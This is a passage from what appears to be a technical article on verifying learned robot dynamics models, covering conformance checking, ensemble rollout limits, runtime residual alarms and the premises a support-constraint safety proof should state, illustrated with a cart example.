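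Reachset conformance treats each time step separately, which is enough to show that a speed limit holds. A property that links several steps requires trace conformance, where the model can reproduce each complete sequence of outputs. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) model contact with separate linear equations for different modes, and add uncertainty to the motion within each mode and to the switch between modes.

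#### Rollout limits and runtime checks

Frauenknecht and colleagues stop a rollout as soon as the members of an ensemble disagree too much. They also stop every rollout after ten steps, because small errors accumulate even where the members agree. On a simulated pendulum, disagreement was low in the same regions where model error was low. The argument assumes that each network can represent the true dynamics, which it cannot do if a payload goes unrecorded. The threshold is also hard to set. The policy exploits the model's errors if the threshold is too loose, and learning becomes unstable if it is too strict, which Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute to value functions overfitting a narrow set of rollouts.

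A runtime residual check compares each prediction with the measurement that follows it while the machine is operating. It does not assume that conditions have stayed the same since training. For example, a model trained on an empty cart may be used when the cart carries 1 kg. If the cart brakes at −5 N from 2 m/s, its next speed is 0.3 m/s higher than predicted, and the check can raise an alarm after that one step.

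Smaller errors take longer to detect. Suppose the residuals have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off falsely about once in 370 steps, or every 37 seconds at ten steps a second. A constant error of 0.03 m/s is hard to distinguish from this noise. Averaging 25 residuals reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 m/s, which makes the error detectable, but collecting them takes 2.5 seconds. The cart in the failed proof exceeded its speed limit after 1.6 seconds. A runtime check therefore has to detect the error while there is still enough time and space to react, and it needs a fallback that does not rely on the rejected model.

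### One premise in a proof

These criteria complement a support constraint, which has a precise job as one premise among several. A union of balls limits how far an accepted query can be from the data, and the Lipschitz-dispersion bound turns that distance into a limit on the error. A convex hull or a density level set does not provide such a distance without further argument. Even with the distance in hand, the limit holds only if the other premises do, so a proof that uses a support constraint should state them:

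- **Region:** which variables the support covers, including the control inputs and the time step, and how far an accepted query can be from the nearest training pair.
- **Error bound:** its value, the region where it holds, and whether its Lipschitz constant comes from physics or from an estimate with a stated confidence.
- **Records:** how far the measurements can differ from the true states, and whether the proof covers the motion between samples.
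- **Hidden state:** which unrecorded quantities can affect the motion, such as payload or road grip, and the range of values the proof allows.
- **Trajectories:** why the real system, and not only the predicted one, stays inside the region.
- **Structure:** any assumption that justifies predictions outside the data, such as the absence of a speed limiter.
- **Probability:** if the bound can fail, how often, over which distribution of queries, and whether per step or per trajectory.

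For the cart, such a statement might assume that the mass is 1 kg and that, at every speed and force in the recorded rectangle, the model's next speed is within 0.02 m/s of the true one. The cart starts from rest under the controller u = 4.8 − 2v. If its speed is between 0 and 1.88 m/s, the force is between 1.04 and 4.8 N, so the pair lies in the rectangle and the error bound applies. The next speed is then at least 0.43 m/s and at most 0.75 × 1.88 + 0.45 + 0.02 = 1.88 m/s, so the argument repeats at every step and the cart never reaches 1.9 m/s at a sampling time. A model error of 0.03 m/s in the rectangle would violate the assumed bound without contradicting the proof. Because the bound is stated, an engineer knows to measure the model's error across the rectangle before relying on the result.
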